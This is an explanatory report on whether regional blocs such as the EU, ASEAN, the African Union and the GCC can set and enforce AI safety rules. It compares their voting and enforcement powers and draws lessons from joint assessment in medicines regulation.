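# Regional blocs and international AI safety coordination

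## Regional blocs and the work of AI safety coordination

Regional AI safety coordination is the attempt by regional blocs to agree on common rules for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) and, where they have the power, to enforce them. Safety here means preventing accidents, deliberate misuse (such as cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons) and the loss of human control over a system. A regional bloc is a standing organisation that neighbouring states have founded by treaty or charter, with its own decision-making bodies and staff. The main examples are the European Union (EU), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union (AU) and the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). Groups of large economies such as the G7 and the G20 are excluded because they have no permanent staff. The question is whether blocs can set and enforce AI safety standards better than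 a global body or a single government can.

Regional blocs are drawing attention as a way to coordinate AI safety mainly because global agreement has come so slowly. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and several countries then set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. Many of the institutes formed an international network in 2024. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), the network was to exchange information about testing and promote mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's risk assessment as valid. The same paper notes that the participants' final statement had no follow-up mechanisms or measurable benchmarks. The AI Impact Summit in India in early 2026 produced more voluntary commitments, as Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise wrote that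 April in Diplomatic Courier. Rivalry explains a good part of the slow progress. States that compete over AI are reluctant to share their assessments, danger thresholds or known vulnerabilities, and *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) treats this constraint as structural. Even direct talks between the two leading powers may do little for other countries. Phar and Li (2026), in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, argue that a hotline between Washington and Beijing would leave Southeast Asia exposed to the side effects of technology developed elsewhere.

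Most governments also cannot examine an advanced model on their own. The work requires specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, a lot of computing power and usually the developer's cooperation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) identifies a shortage of tools for systematic risk assessment, immature monitoring and weak regulators. It proposes a global pool of testing platforms, benchmark datasets and assessment tools, but sharing what no country can provide alone makes just as much sense for eleven neighbours.

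### The four blocs

The EU has 27 member states. Its population is 452 million, according to Eurostat figures in Euronews' *Where is the EU's population growing the most?* (2026), and its economy produces roughly $20 trillion a year, about as much as China's. It grew out of the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, and its core is still economic. Goods, services, money and people cross borders freely in a single market with common rules, and the EU's power over AI comes from that market. When Britain left in 2020, the EU lost one of Europe's strongest centres of AI research.

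ASEAN began on 8 August 1967, when Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand signed a declaration in Bangkok. It now has eleven members. The newest, Timor-Leste, joined on 26 October 2025, according to ASEAN. ASEAN (2026) puts its population at 682.7 million. The members' combined output exceeds $4 trillion, which would make the group the world's fifth-largest economy if it were one country, according to The Globalist's *Southeast Asia as a Powerhouse* (2026). ASEAN exists to keep peace among its members and help their economies grow, and its Secretariat coordinates the members but does not govern them.

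African leaders launched the AU in 2002 to replace the Organisation of African Unity. It promotes peace and the continent's political and economic integration, and its 55 member states are the most of the four blocs. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a Cambridge study of regional and economic forums, gives its population as 1.3 billion, but United Nations estimates passed 1.5 billion in 2024. Its members' combined economy is only around $3 trillion.

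The GCC is a bloc of six monarchies: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It was founded on 25 May 1981 and aims at cooperation and integration "across various fields", according to Gulf Industry. Its population is much smaller than those of the other blocs, at 62.8 million in 2025 according to Qatar News Agency's *GCC-Stat*, but it is rich. GDN Online reports an economy of about $2.4 trillion, some 2% of world output. That is more than half the size of ASEAN's economy, though the GCC has less than a tenth of ASEAN's population.

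The four differ most in what they can make their members do. A supranational organisation can make law that binds its members, and sometimes private firms, without each state's separate consent. The EU is the only one of the four that regularly works this way. Its AI Act of 2024 governs the development and use of AI in every member state, and *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive AI law. An intergovernmental organisation acts only through agreement among its member governments, which then carry out the decisions themselves. ASEAN is the clear example, having traditionally worked by consensus through roadmaps, declarations and working groups (Lowy Institute, *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach*). The legal scholar Han-Wei Liu writes that its AI guides set a "voluntary normative floor" (abstract in Legal Theory Blog,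 *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN*, 2026), while Vietnam and Thailand write their own statutes. The AU and the GCC work much more like ASEAN than like the EU. The EU itself, however, is largely intergovernmental in foreign and defence policy.

### What coordination consists of

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-used inventory of the work, lists eight functions that international institutions might perform. Four concern research and access to the technology, such as building AI jointly or spreading its benefits. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. In practice, safety coordination consists of five tasks, most of which derive from the second group.

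- Writing standards. The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and bans some, including certain manipulative ones.
- Testing systems. Britain's AI Security Institute leads the science of evaluating models, in the judgement of IGCC's *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*.
- Collecting incident reports. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, has incident reporting already in operation.
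- Checking compliance. An auditor might compare a developer's own test records with what the standard demands.
- Enforcing. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each banned the chatbot Grok because people were using it to make deepfakes.

Only one of those examples comes from a bloc. Two come from national governments and one from an American state. National and state governments have therefore done most of this work, though blocs may still be suited to the other tasks.

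The tasks also differ in how much authority they need. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, proposes binding rules only for extreme risks that cross borders, such as loss of control over frontier systems, and only for systems above a threshold of computing power and capability. Shared evaluation methods and a common format for incident reports would be voluntary, and nearly everything else would stay with national governments. A bloc with no power to impose penalties could coordinate the voluntary measures well.

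Ho and colleagues also explain why national rules may fall short. People can use an AI product across borders, and the damage from accidents or misuse crosses borders too, so a careful state remains exposed to harm from a careless one. Fear of falling behind competitors also discourages governments from regulating at all. Both arguments support international cooperation, but neither shows that it should be regional. The second counts against regional cooperation if the competitors that matter are on other continents.

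As of December 2026, the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are American and Chinese. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models available to the public. Chinese companies such as Moonshot make the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. None of the four blocs has a developer at that level. The EU comes nearest, with Mistral AI in Paris. In the Gulf, a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi trains the Falcon models. Turobov (2025), in *ASEAN's AI 'Third Way' is a masterclass in geopolitical strategy*, calls Southeast Asia a region "without a single global AI champion", which is also true of Africa.

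### What "better placed" means

Five tests decide whether a body is better placed than its rivals, and the answer can change from one task to the next.

A government can give orders to a company on its own soil, but a bloc has to influence developers from outside, chiefly by setting conditions for entry to its market. Its influence therefore depends on how much a developer would lose by staying away. Turobov and colleagues say that the EU can enforce the AI Act abroad only by excluding firms from its market, which they think hurts EU users as much as foreign firms. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because a regulator can fine a company that sells access to a model but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

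Technical capacity is the ability to find out what a model does without relying on the developer's claims. Pooling this capacity should be a bloc's great advantage, but members can share only what they have. ASEAN can draw on Singapore, which has built a testing toolkit called AI Verify, while other blocs have less to share. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) proposes regional hubs in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta to build this expertise outside the richest capitals.

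A body's speed depends on how long it takes to make a rule and how long it takes to change one. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and the law entered into force in August 2024, which is quick for an international body. But ChatGPT came out in between, and legislators had to add duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks.

Members comply when their governments carry out what the bloc has decided, and signatures are poor evidence of this. A member may adopt a guide and never hire anyone to apply it. For that reason, Turobov and colleagues treat training as a form of enforcement, since no one can compel a country that lacks the staff to run complex safety checks.

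Acceptance by those governed means acceptance by the citizens, firms and states that live under the rules. Countries that had no part in writing a standard have less reason to respect it, and blocs can give small states a share in the drafting that they would not get in Washington or Beijing. ICT4Peace argues that no binding regime on extreme risks will win broad support unless the same bargain gives poorer countries access to AI.

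Meeting one test can make another harder to meet. ASEAN's habit of consensus helps acceptance, but it slows decisions and leaves compliance to each member's goodwill. An American regulator would have excellent reach but very little acceptance across most of the world.

### The case for a regional level, and the doubts

Advocates of regional blocs mainly argue that they can act quickly. In September 2026, the Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* argued that fewer, better-aligned members can legislate and enforce faster than a global consensus allows. It also argued that regions can focus on the risks that concern them most, such as deepfakes in Southeast Asian elections, and that tying AI rules to trade agreements would give them force. The evidence for these claims is thin. The example of speed is the EU AI Act, but the EU has lawmaking powers that ASEAN lacks. The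 model for the trade link is an agreement between two countries, Singapore and Australia, rather than one made by a bloc. The article concedes that a dominant economy may steer a region's standards and that differences in rules between blocs could burden developers.

Other supporters see a somewhat different role for blocs. Tomar thinks regional bodies build trust and lower compliance costs, and wants them to focus more on creating markets than on constraining firms. A bloc could achieve her goals and do very little for safety. An article in UN Today, written before the AI Act passed, describes blocs as coordinators between their members and organisations such as the OECD, but acknowledges that no other bloc has institutions as mature as the EU's.

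Sceptics reply that regional rules will fragment, that most of them lack any backing, and that countries may undercut one another to attract investment. Turobov and colleagues answer each of these objections. Even the AI Act, the strongest case, seemed to be losing support among EU officials, according to Bayer (2025) in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*. In China, 环球网's commentary *如何看待AI治理“第三条道路”的探索* (2026) discussed the Lowy article and called the regional path a necessary supplement to the main global track that might bridge different systems of AI governance.

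Some critics doubt that AI safety coordination should be organized by geography at all. Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, prefers many overlapping networks, each made up of the participants its task requires. Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* describes a strategy in which a few key countries regulate at home and let the effects spread abroad, for instance through export controls on chips, without an international body. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, finds that agreements between pairs of countries are moving fastest. The American and British safety institutes signed the first formal partnership of this kind in April 2024, although their countries share no regional bloc.

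## How blocs make rules that bind their members

A partnership between two safety institutes lasts only as long as both want it. A bloc can bind its members more firmly, but only if they have given up part of their right to refuse. States can agree to decide by vote instead of by consensus, so that a government may have to follow a rule it opposed. In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) call this pooling. States can also delegate a task to a secretariat, agency or court that does not answer to any one government. A bloc may do one without the other. It may decide by majority vote but employ nobody to check that members comply, or it may have a capable secretariat that cannot issue a standard until every member agrees.

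The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical rule that requires developers to report a serious AI incident to a regulator within 15 days of learning of it. (The EU's AI Act already sets the same deadline for providers of high-risk systems.) Someone has to propose such a rule, governments have to adopt it, it has to become law in each member state, and someone has to penalise the developers and governments that ignore it.

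### The European Union

In most areas only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law, so governments that want a reporting rule have to persuade the Commission first. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, must then both approve the same text.

The Council adopts about 80% of EU legislation by qualified majority. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, this requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, or about 294 million people. Thirteen states of any size can block a proposal, because only 14 then remain in favour. A smaller group can also block it if it includes at least four states that together hold more than 35% of the population. An abstention counts as a vote against.

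The four-state minimum has already mattered for AI. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the most general AI models in the draft AI Act and asked for codes of conduct instead. Those three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, but they could not have blocked the law without a fourth government. They dropped their opposition, and all 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024.

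Under the Ioannina compromise, governments that fall short of a blocking minority can still have a vote postponed while the Council looks for a solution, according to CVCE, a Luxembourg archive on European integration. Since April 2017, they have needed only 55% of the population required for a blocking minority, or about 19% of the EU's total.

A single EU member state can veto a law only in the "limited number of sensitive areas" where the Council must be unanimous (Council of the EU, *Voting system*). Hungary used such a veto to hold up a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine from December 2023 until February 2024. A reporting duty for companies would count as a single-market rule, so one state could not veto it, but one state probably could veto a similar duty for military AI.

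If the Council and Parliament adopt the rule as a regulation, it applies directly in every member state without national legislation. A directive, the other main form of EU law, sets a goal and leaves each state to pass its own laws to meet it. The Commission can take a government that obstructs the rule to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay, for ignoring an earlier judgment on asylum. Hungary refused, and the Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds. The Commission can also fine companies directly, including providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Commission has about 32,000 staff, and the EU's budget for 2026 is roughly €190 billion.

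### ASEAN

In ASEAN, the reporting rule would probably start with the Digital Ministers Meeting, one of the ministerial bodies listed in the January 2026 reprint of the ASEAN charter. The ministers would send it to the Economic Community Council and then to the Summit of heads of government. The Secretary-General monitors how members carry out agreements and writes an annual report, but has no formal right to propose laws.

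The *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) bases ASEAN's decisions on "consultation and consensus". Consensus is a little looser than unanimity, since a government can dislike a text and let it pass, but any of the eleven members can block a rule by objecting outright. Where members cannot agree, the charter lets the Summit choose another way of deciding. The leaders at the Summit also work by consensus, so the veto remains.

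The charter also includes ASEAN Minus X, under which some members go ahead with a commitment and the others join later. It covers only economic commitments, and members must first agree by consensus to use it. A member that opposes the reporting rule could therefore block both the rule and a smaller group's attempt to adopt it within ASEAN. Willing governments would then have to sign a separate agreement.

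Even if all eleven members agreed, the rule would need action in eleven national legal systems, because the charter obliges members to take "all necessary measures", including domestic legislation. A company in Manila would have no duty to report until the Philippines had acted. A government could agree at the Summit and then leave the bill unpassed in its own parliament for years.

Enforcement is also left to governments. Under the dispute settlement protocol that ASEAN (2010) adopted, only a member state can complain, and it starts by asking the other state for consultations. Neither the Secretariat nor a person harmed by an unreported incident can bring a case. Unresolved disputes and serious breaches of the charter go to the Summit, where the accused government takes part in the consensus decision. A government seems very unlikely to risk its relations with a neighbour over a late incident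 report.

The ASEAN Secretariat in Jakarta has a few hundred staff. Members fund it in equal shares, so Laos contributes as much as Singapore, which limits the total to what the poorest members can afford. Representatives of the member states review its budget every year. According to ASEAN, they met for three days in August 2025 to review the 2026 budget.

### The African Union

The AU's founding texts are much closer to the EU's than to ASEAN's. A member state can put the reporting rule on the agenda of the Assembly of heads of state by submitting it sixty days before the session. The Executive Council of ministers then examines it, and the AU's Commission must work out its cost before the Assembly can adopt it.

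Under its Constitutive Act, the African Union (AU) makes decisions by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of its member states. If all 55 can vote, 37 votes are enough to adopt a rule, so no single state can block it. States that owe the AU two years of contributions lose their vote, and governments that came to power in a coup cannot take part.

Under the African Union's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council*, the Assembly can issue regulations, which bind every member and take effect thirty days after publication. A member that ignores one risks sanctions, which may include cutting its transport and communication links with the rest of the continent. In principle, 37 governments could therefore impose a 15-day reporting duty on all 55 members within a couple of months.

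The Assembly has made little use of this power. It mostly issues decisions and declarations without saying whether they count as regulations, and it uses treaties for lasting obligations. Treaties bind only the states that ratify them, and the African data protection convention took nine years to get the fifteen ratifications it needed. Speeding up ratification was on the agenda again when the AU's ministers met in July 2026 (African Union, 2026). If the reporting rule were a treaty, no state could veto it for the others, but any state could avoid being bound by not ratifying it.

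No court would intervene, because the Court of Justice provided for in the African Union's Constitutive Act does not exist yet. In February 2026, Kenya's President William Ruto was still asking for a report on what it would take to set one up, according to allAfrica's *Ruto Proposes Scaling AU Peace Fund to $1 Billion*. Until the court exists, the Assembly interprets the Act.

An older decision gives some idea of how members would behave. In 2016 AU leaders agreed to fund the organisation with a 0.2% levy on imports. In 2025 the chair of the AU Commission complained that only 17 states had introduced it (African Union, *AUC Chairperson expressed gratitude to President Teodoro Obiang Nguema Mbasogo*, 2025). A reporting rule would cost members less than a levy, so compliance might be better. But AI oversight is more complicated and less familiar than a levy, which finance ministries already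 know how to run.

The African Union is also short of money. Its *Decisions* (2025) set the 2026 budget at $796 million, with $200 million coming from member states' regular contributions and $492.7 million from outside partners. Partners fund an even larger share of programmes (77%), the part of the budget that would probably have to pay for an incident office. In mid-2026 the Commission's chair said that the AU had only 30% of the staff and about 25% of the budget it needed, according to Channel Africa's *AU operating with only 30% of its required staffing levels*.

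### The Gulf Cooperation Council

The GCC's Ministerial Council, made up of the six foreign ministers, proposes policies and prepares the meetings of the Supreme Council, which is made up of the heads of state. Proposals also go back to the national governments. In December 2025, for example, the Supreme Council welcomed Bahrain's programme for its year as chair and had the ministers send it to each member for study, according to the GCC.

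The GCC's Supreme Council normally meets once a year, usually in December, and "substantive matters" require unanimity (Middle East Institute, 2026). One vote against the reporting rule would therefore block it. However, the GCC counts only the states that attend and vote, and four of the six make a quorum. Four governments could adopt the rule while two stayed away, although the absent two probably would not apply it. The Ministerial Council can also pass recommendations by simple majority, so a voluntary reporting scheme would be much easier to pass than a mandatory one.

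The GCC's charter aims for the six member states to "formulate similar regulations", but each government issues its own, and the charter does not give the Council's decisions direct force inside the member states. The GCC's economic agreement goes further in places. In it, the members promise to unify their investment laws and adopt common standards for all products, and a reporting rule might fit within those standards. But common laws can take a long time to introduce. The six agreed on a framework for value-added tax in 2016. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates introduced the tax in January 2018 and Oman in 2021, but Kuwait and Qatar still had not done so in mid-2025.

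The General Secretariat in Riyadh monitors implementation and writes reports, but it cannot penalise anyone. Members share its budget equally. The Supreme Council can form a separate commission for each dispute about the charter, but the commission can only send its opinion back to the Council.

### Putting authority on a scale

*Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) quantifies rules like these for 76 international organisations. It covers six kinds of decision: making policy, changing the constitution, setting the budget, dealing with members that do not pay, admitting members and suspending them. For each, it records which bodies take part at each stage and how they decide. The coding scheme (Hooghe and Marks, chapter 2) has 34 items and yields 57 to 134 observations per organisation per year, depending on how many bodies and policy streams the organisation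 has. An algorithm combines these observations into one score for delegation and one for pooling. The current dataset, *International authority* (2023), covers 1950 to 2019.

Scoring delegation and pooling separately suits these four blocs. Judged by the founding texts alone, the EU should rank high on delegation and well above ASEAN and the GCC on pooling. The AU is harder to score. Its two-thirds rule gives up more of the veto than ASEAN or the GCC has accepted, and a measure based on written rules will credit the AU with that authority whether or not anyone uses it. The import levy is a reason not to read such a score as a forecast of compliance.

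### Fewer and more similar members

Simple arithmetic lends some support to the Lowy Institute's claim that a few like-minded states can act faster. Suppose that each government independently has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, and that any government can veto it. Six governments would all agree about 74% of the time, eleven about 57%, and 55 about 6%. The 193 members of the United Nations would almost never all agree. Governments do not really decide independently, but agreement surely still gets harder as the group grows. Similarity should help too, because it makes each government more likely to accept.

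In the same model, the voting rule matters much more than the number of members. If each government has only a 75% chance of accepting a less popular proposal, six governments with vetoes will adopt it 18% of the time, while 27 governments that need 15 votes will adopt it about 99% of the time, ignoring the population requirement.

Founding treaties provide a rough check on whether smaller blocs bring agreements into force faster. ASEAN's leaders signed their charter in November 2007, and it took effect in December 2008, after all ten members at the time had ratified it. African leaders adopted the AU's Constitutive Act in July 2000, and it was in force by May 2001, about two months quicker. The Act involved 53 states but needed ratification by only two-thirds of them. The comparison does not favour the smaller group, but two treaties prove little, and leaders care more about founding an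 organisation than about most of what it does later.

There is better evidence that similar members will cooperate on more subjects. In *Online appendix to "A Theory of International Organization"*, Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) argue that a sense of community among members helps an organisation expand the range of policies it handles, and they test this against rival explanations such as trade between the members. This suggests that a close-knit bloc is more likely to take up AI, but not that it would decide quickly once it had.

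The GCC is the hardest case for the claim. It is the smallest of the four blocs, and its charter opens by citing the members' shared characteristics and "similar systems". Yet the six never adopted the common currency they had planned for 2010, because Oman withdrew in 2006 and the United Arab Emirates in 2009. On 5 June 2017, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain cut diplomatic and transport links with Qatar, which they accused of supporting extremists. The rift lasted until January 2021. Only the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar attended the December 2017 summit, which was planned for two days but ended after one. The Supreme Council could have set up a dispute commission, but it never did. Technical officials from the six countries kept meeting in some committees, so work on something like a common incident form might have survived, but a new binding rule would have needed the agreement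 of governments that had cut diplomatic ties.

The European Economic Community also had trouble binding its members when it was small. It had six members in 1965, when France withdrew its ministers from the Council for about seven months, largely to resist the move to majority voting. The compromise that brought France back left each government with something close to a veto. Regular voting on market rules came only after the Single European Act of 1986, when there were twelve members. This fits Hooghe and Marks's account of delegation, in which states hand over tasks to cope with the costs of cooperation, and those costs grow with the size of the organisation. Six governments can settle most things informally, so they have less reason to build the voting rules and independent staff that would hold them together during disputes.

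ASEAN's members are far more varied than the Gulf monarchies, and they too have failed to reach consensus. In July 2012 ASEAN's foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement for the first time in the organisation's 45 years, because they could not agree on how to mention the South China Sea. Some members have claims there against China and others do not, and because ASEAN decides by consensus, this disagreement blocked the whole statement.

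Similar states can also be rivals, which is a particular problem with AI. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both want to be the Gulf's centre for AI and are building data centres and models with state money. If either ruler voted for the 15-day rule, he would be voting to make his own state's developers disclose their failures to competitors.

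## Shared scientific assessment in medicines regulation

Governments that would block a common rule may still agree to share the work of applying their own rules. Medicines regulators have done this for three decades, using data that drug companies guard from rivals as closely as AI developers guard theirs. A company that wants to sell a new drug must convince a regulator that the drug works, that its benefits outweigh its harms and that the factory produces consistent batches. It submits a dossier of trial results, laboratory data and manufacturing records. Without cooperation, each country's regulator reads the same dossier and asks much the same questions.

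In a joint assessment, experts from several national regulators review one application and write one opinion. In the EU, a central authority can use that opinion to grant a licence for the whole bloc. Elsewhere, each national regulator uses the opinion to make its own decision, a practice called reliance. Much of the difference between Europe's results and those of other regions comes from whether licences are granted centrally or by each country.

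### The European procedure

National agencies do most of the scientific work of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which dates from 1995. They make more than 5,000 experts available to it, according to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026).

Companies must use EMA's centralised procedure for drugs made by biotechnology, for gene and cell therapies, and for new treatments for conditions such as cancer, diabetes, viral infections and rare diseases. They may also use it for other important innovations. National regulators handle most generics (copies of drugs whose patents have expired) and most non-prescription medicines, and they license 90% of the medicines entering the EU market. Member states can recognise a licence that one of them has already issued, so a company with a generic can avoid 27 full reviews. The EU therefore reserves its most demanding form of cooperation for a small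 group of products that many national agencies would struggle to judge alone.

EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* describes how the review works. A company sends EMA a single application. EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, whose members come from the national agencies, appoints two members to lead the review, each with a team. The teams write their reports independently, so one can catch what the other misses. Other committee members then check the reasoning, and a separate safety committee examines the company's plan for managing risks once the drug is on sale. National inspectors may visit the factory or the sites that ran the trials.

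By day 120 the committee has merged all this into one report and a list of questions. The clock then stops, usually for about three months, while the company prepares its answers. The two teams assess the answers, and by day 180 the committee normally has a new list of outstanding problems. The clock stops again for about a month so the company can address them. If serious objections remain, the company may have to defend its application in person. The committee can also consult outside specialists and patients. It must adopt an opinion by day 210.

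The committee usually reaches consensus, but a majority is enough, and EMA publishes the names and arguments of members who disagree. A company that receives an unfavourable opinion can ask for a re-examination under two new lead assessors, but it cannot submit new evidence. No government has a veto at this stage, so Denmark, for example, cannot block the committee's opinion on diabetes drugs from the Danish company Novo Nordisk.

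The European Commission, not EMA, decides whether to license a medicine that EMA has assessed. It makes this binding decision within 67 days of receiving EMA's opinion, and the licence is valid in every member state as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, according to EMA's *Authorisation of medicines*. Each country still decides what its health system will pay for the drug, so patients in one country may wait much longer than their neighbours for a medicine that is legal to sell in both.

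The whole procedure took an average of 421 days in 2025, down from 434 in 2024 (EMA's *Key figures in 2025*). Companies' pauses to answer questions averaged 159 days, down from a peak of 205 in 2022, partly because the committee now discusses every request for a longer pause. The fast track for drugs that meet a serious unmet need took 209 days, but EMA recommended only three medicines that way. In all, it recommended 104 medicines in 2025 and rejected seven. Companies withdrew another 20 applications before the committee gave an opinion, mostly because their data were too weak.

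A new EU law on medicines will cut the assessment from 210 days to 180 and the number of scientific committees for human medicines from five to two, EMA says. The law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (RAPS, 2026), and member states have until 2028 to adapt.

Companies pay for nearly all of this. Fees brought in €544 million of EMA's €600 million budget in 2025, and the EU contributed only 8.3% of the agency's income. An application for a new active substance brought in about €720,000 on average, but more than half of the fee income came from annual charges on medicines already on the market. These charges give EMA a steady income, though the agency depends largely on the industry it oversees for its funding.

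EMA passed €235 million on to the national agencies that did the work, which they shared unevenly. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden together received about a third of the money, and six of the 29 countries in EMA's breakdown received more than half. The Netherlands received €26.4 million. Romania, which has slightly more people, received less than €1 million, and Cyprus received €3,500. The EU's medicines system relies on the expertise of about a dozen of the 30 countries it covers.

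### How much work a joint review saves

If ten national agencies each spend 200 hours on each of the same 100 files a year, they use 200,000 hours in total. Suppose they instead reviewed each file jointly in 300 hours, longer than a single agency would take because two teams would check each other. Each agency would then spend 20 hours on local matters, such as labels in its own language or whether the drug will keep in its climate. Each file would take 500 hours in all, so 100 files would take 50,000 hours, saving the agencies three-quarters of their time.

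The figures are invented, but EMA has published a few real ones. For major changes to medicines already on sale, such as a new use, the lead assessor's team averaged 277 hours per application, based on ten applications, and the second team averaged 135, based on three. EMA warns that the sample is too small to be representative. Still, the averages suggest that 300 hours is low for a completely new drug, though a simple generic should need far less.

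An error in that number would matter less than one might expect. The saving depends mainly on how much work each agency repeats at home:

| Case | Hours per file | Hours for 100 files |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate reviews | 10 × 200 = 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Joint review, 20 local hours each | 300 + 10 × 20 = 500 | 50,000 |
| Joint review twice as long, 20 local hours each | 600 + 10 × 20 = 800 | 80,000 |
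| Joint review, 100 local hours each | 300 + 10 × 100 = 1,300 | 130,000 |
| Joint review, then ten full national reviews | 300 + 10 × 200 = 2,300 | 230,000 |

Even if the joint review takes twice as long, it still saves 60% of review hours. The saving falls to 35% if each agency repeats half of its old review, and disappears if each spends 170 hours on local review. If agencies distrust the joint review and repeat their old reviews in full, the total work is greater than with no joint review.

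The agencies also share the savings unequally. If two strong agencies do all the joint reviewing, each spends 15,000 hours on it and 2,000 on local checks, which is 15% less than the 20,000 hours it spent before. The other eight cut their work from 20,000 hours to 2,000. If one agency led every review alone, it would need 32,000 hours and would have little reason to continue unless someone paid it. EMA does pay its lead agencies, but other regions have found such payments much harder to arrange.

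### Joint opinions with separate national licences

The East African Community, a smaller bloc whose members also belong to the African Union, began harmonising medicines regulation in 2012, starting with generics. At first its regulators sent staff to Copenhagen to join review sessions run by the World Health Organization (WHO). That proved unsustainable, according to *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*, and the sessions moved to East Africa.

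Seven regulators take part in the East African Community's shared assessment of medicines, including separate ones for mainland Tanzania and Zanzibar. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the East African Community* gives the timetable. Tanzania's agency receives the application and checks that it is complete, and Uganda's agency leads the factory inspection. Two agencies write the first review, which all seven meet to discuss around day 90. The company may then face up to three rounds of questions, and it should have a final recommendation by day 300.

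In Europe the company would be nearly finished at this point, but in East Africa it has to apply to each country separately because the bloc's secretariat has no power to license medicines. It must also pay a registration fee in each country, as *Industrial perceptions of medicines regulatory harmonization in the East African Community* explains. National regulators are supposed to decide within three months of the joint opinion.

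Mashingia and colleagues describe the early results in *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative*. In ten joint sessions from 2015 onwards, the regulators considered 83 applications and recommended 36. The median time from application to final opinion was 372 days, of which companies spent 170 answering questions. The joint process looks faster than EMA's, but it covers simpler products and ends with a recommendation instead of a licence, so it is better compared with earlier national assessments in East Africa. These took about 24 months in 2012, and for products that went through joint review the time had fallen to between 8 and 14 months by 2017.

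In about ten years, the East African procedure held 25 sessions, covered 202 products and produced 107 recommendations, according to *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities*. That is about 20 products a year for seven regulators. National licensing remained slow, and all five authorities examined missed the 116-day target by a wide margin. In the survey reported in *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*, every company that had used the procedure reported delays in getting its national licences, some of more than a year. Many had decided it was quicker to apply to each country directly, so they went back to the separate reviews that the scheme was meant to replace.

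Southern Africa has a similar scheme called ZaZiBoNa, after Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, which started it in 2013. All 16 members of the Southern African Development Community have since joined, though only nine were active when researchers surveyed them. One national agency reviews each dossier, another checks the review, and the WHO oversees quality. By December 2021 the scheme had assessed 333 dossiers, taking a median of 12 months to reach a recommendation (*Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*).

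A recommendation does not make a drug available, so the share of national registrations that come from joint reviews is a more useful measure. *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe* reports that ZaZiBoNa accounted for 11% of the country's registrations in 2017, 4% in 2018 and 11% in 2019. The share was low even though Zimbabwe helped found the scheme and leads some of its reviews. One reason may be that a product qualifies only if the company has applied to at least two of the participating countries.

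Fees are also an obstacle. A company that expects few sales in Burundi or South Sudan has little reason to pay to apply there, and without a national application the joint opinion has no effect in that country. The regulators earn money from separate applications and would lose it under a single regional licence. The EU avoided this conflict by charging one fee and dividing it.

The burden also falls on a few agencies. The seven East African regulators have 187 factory inspectors, according to *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)*. Tanzania has 92 of them, Uganda 37 and Kenya 31, while South Sudan has three and Burundi two. If Tanzania's agency has a backlog, everyone who depends on it waits. But Burundi's two inspectors could not cover the factories that supply their country, so they gain a lot from shared inspection, and they learn beside more experienced colleagues.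 A calculation of hours leaves out benefits such as training and mutual trust, which ZaZiBoNa's founders listed among their aims along with a lighter workload, according to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*.

The African Medicines Agency is meant to link such schemes across the continent. The AU adopted the agency's founding treaty in 2019, and the agency began operating in Kigali in October 2025. It inaugurated its technical committees on 26 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). Cameroon Tribune's *Production de médicaments* (2026) reports that there are seven committees, whose subjects include vaccines, clinical trials and medical devices. On 27 October the agency opened two centres, one to train regulators and one to help local manufacturers get products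 to market.

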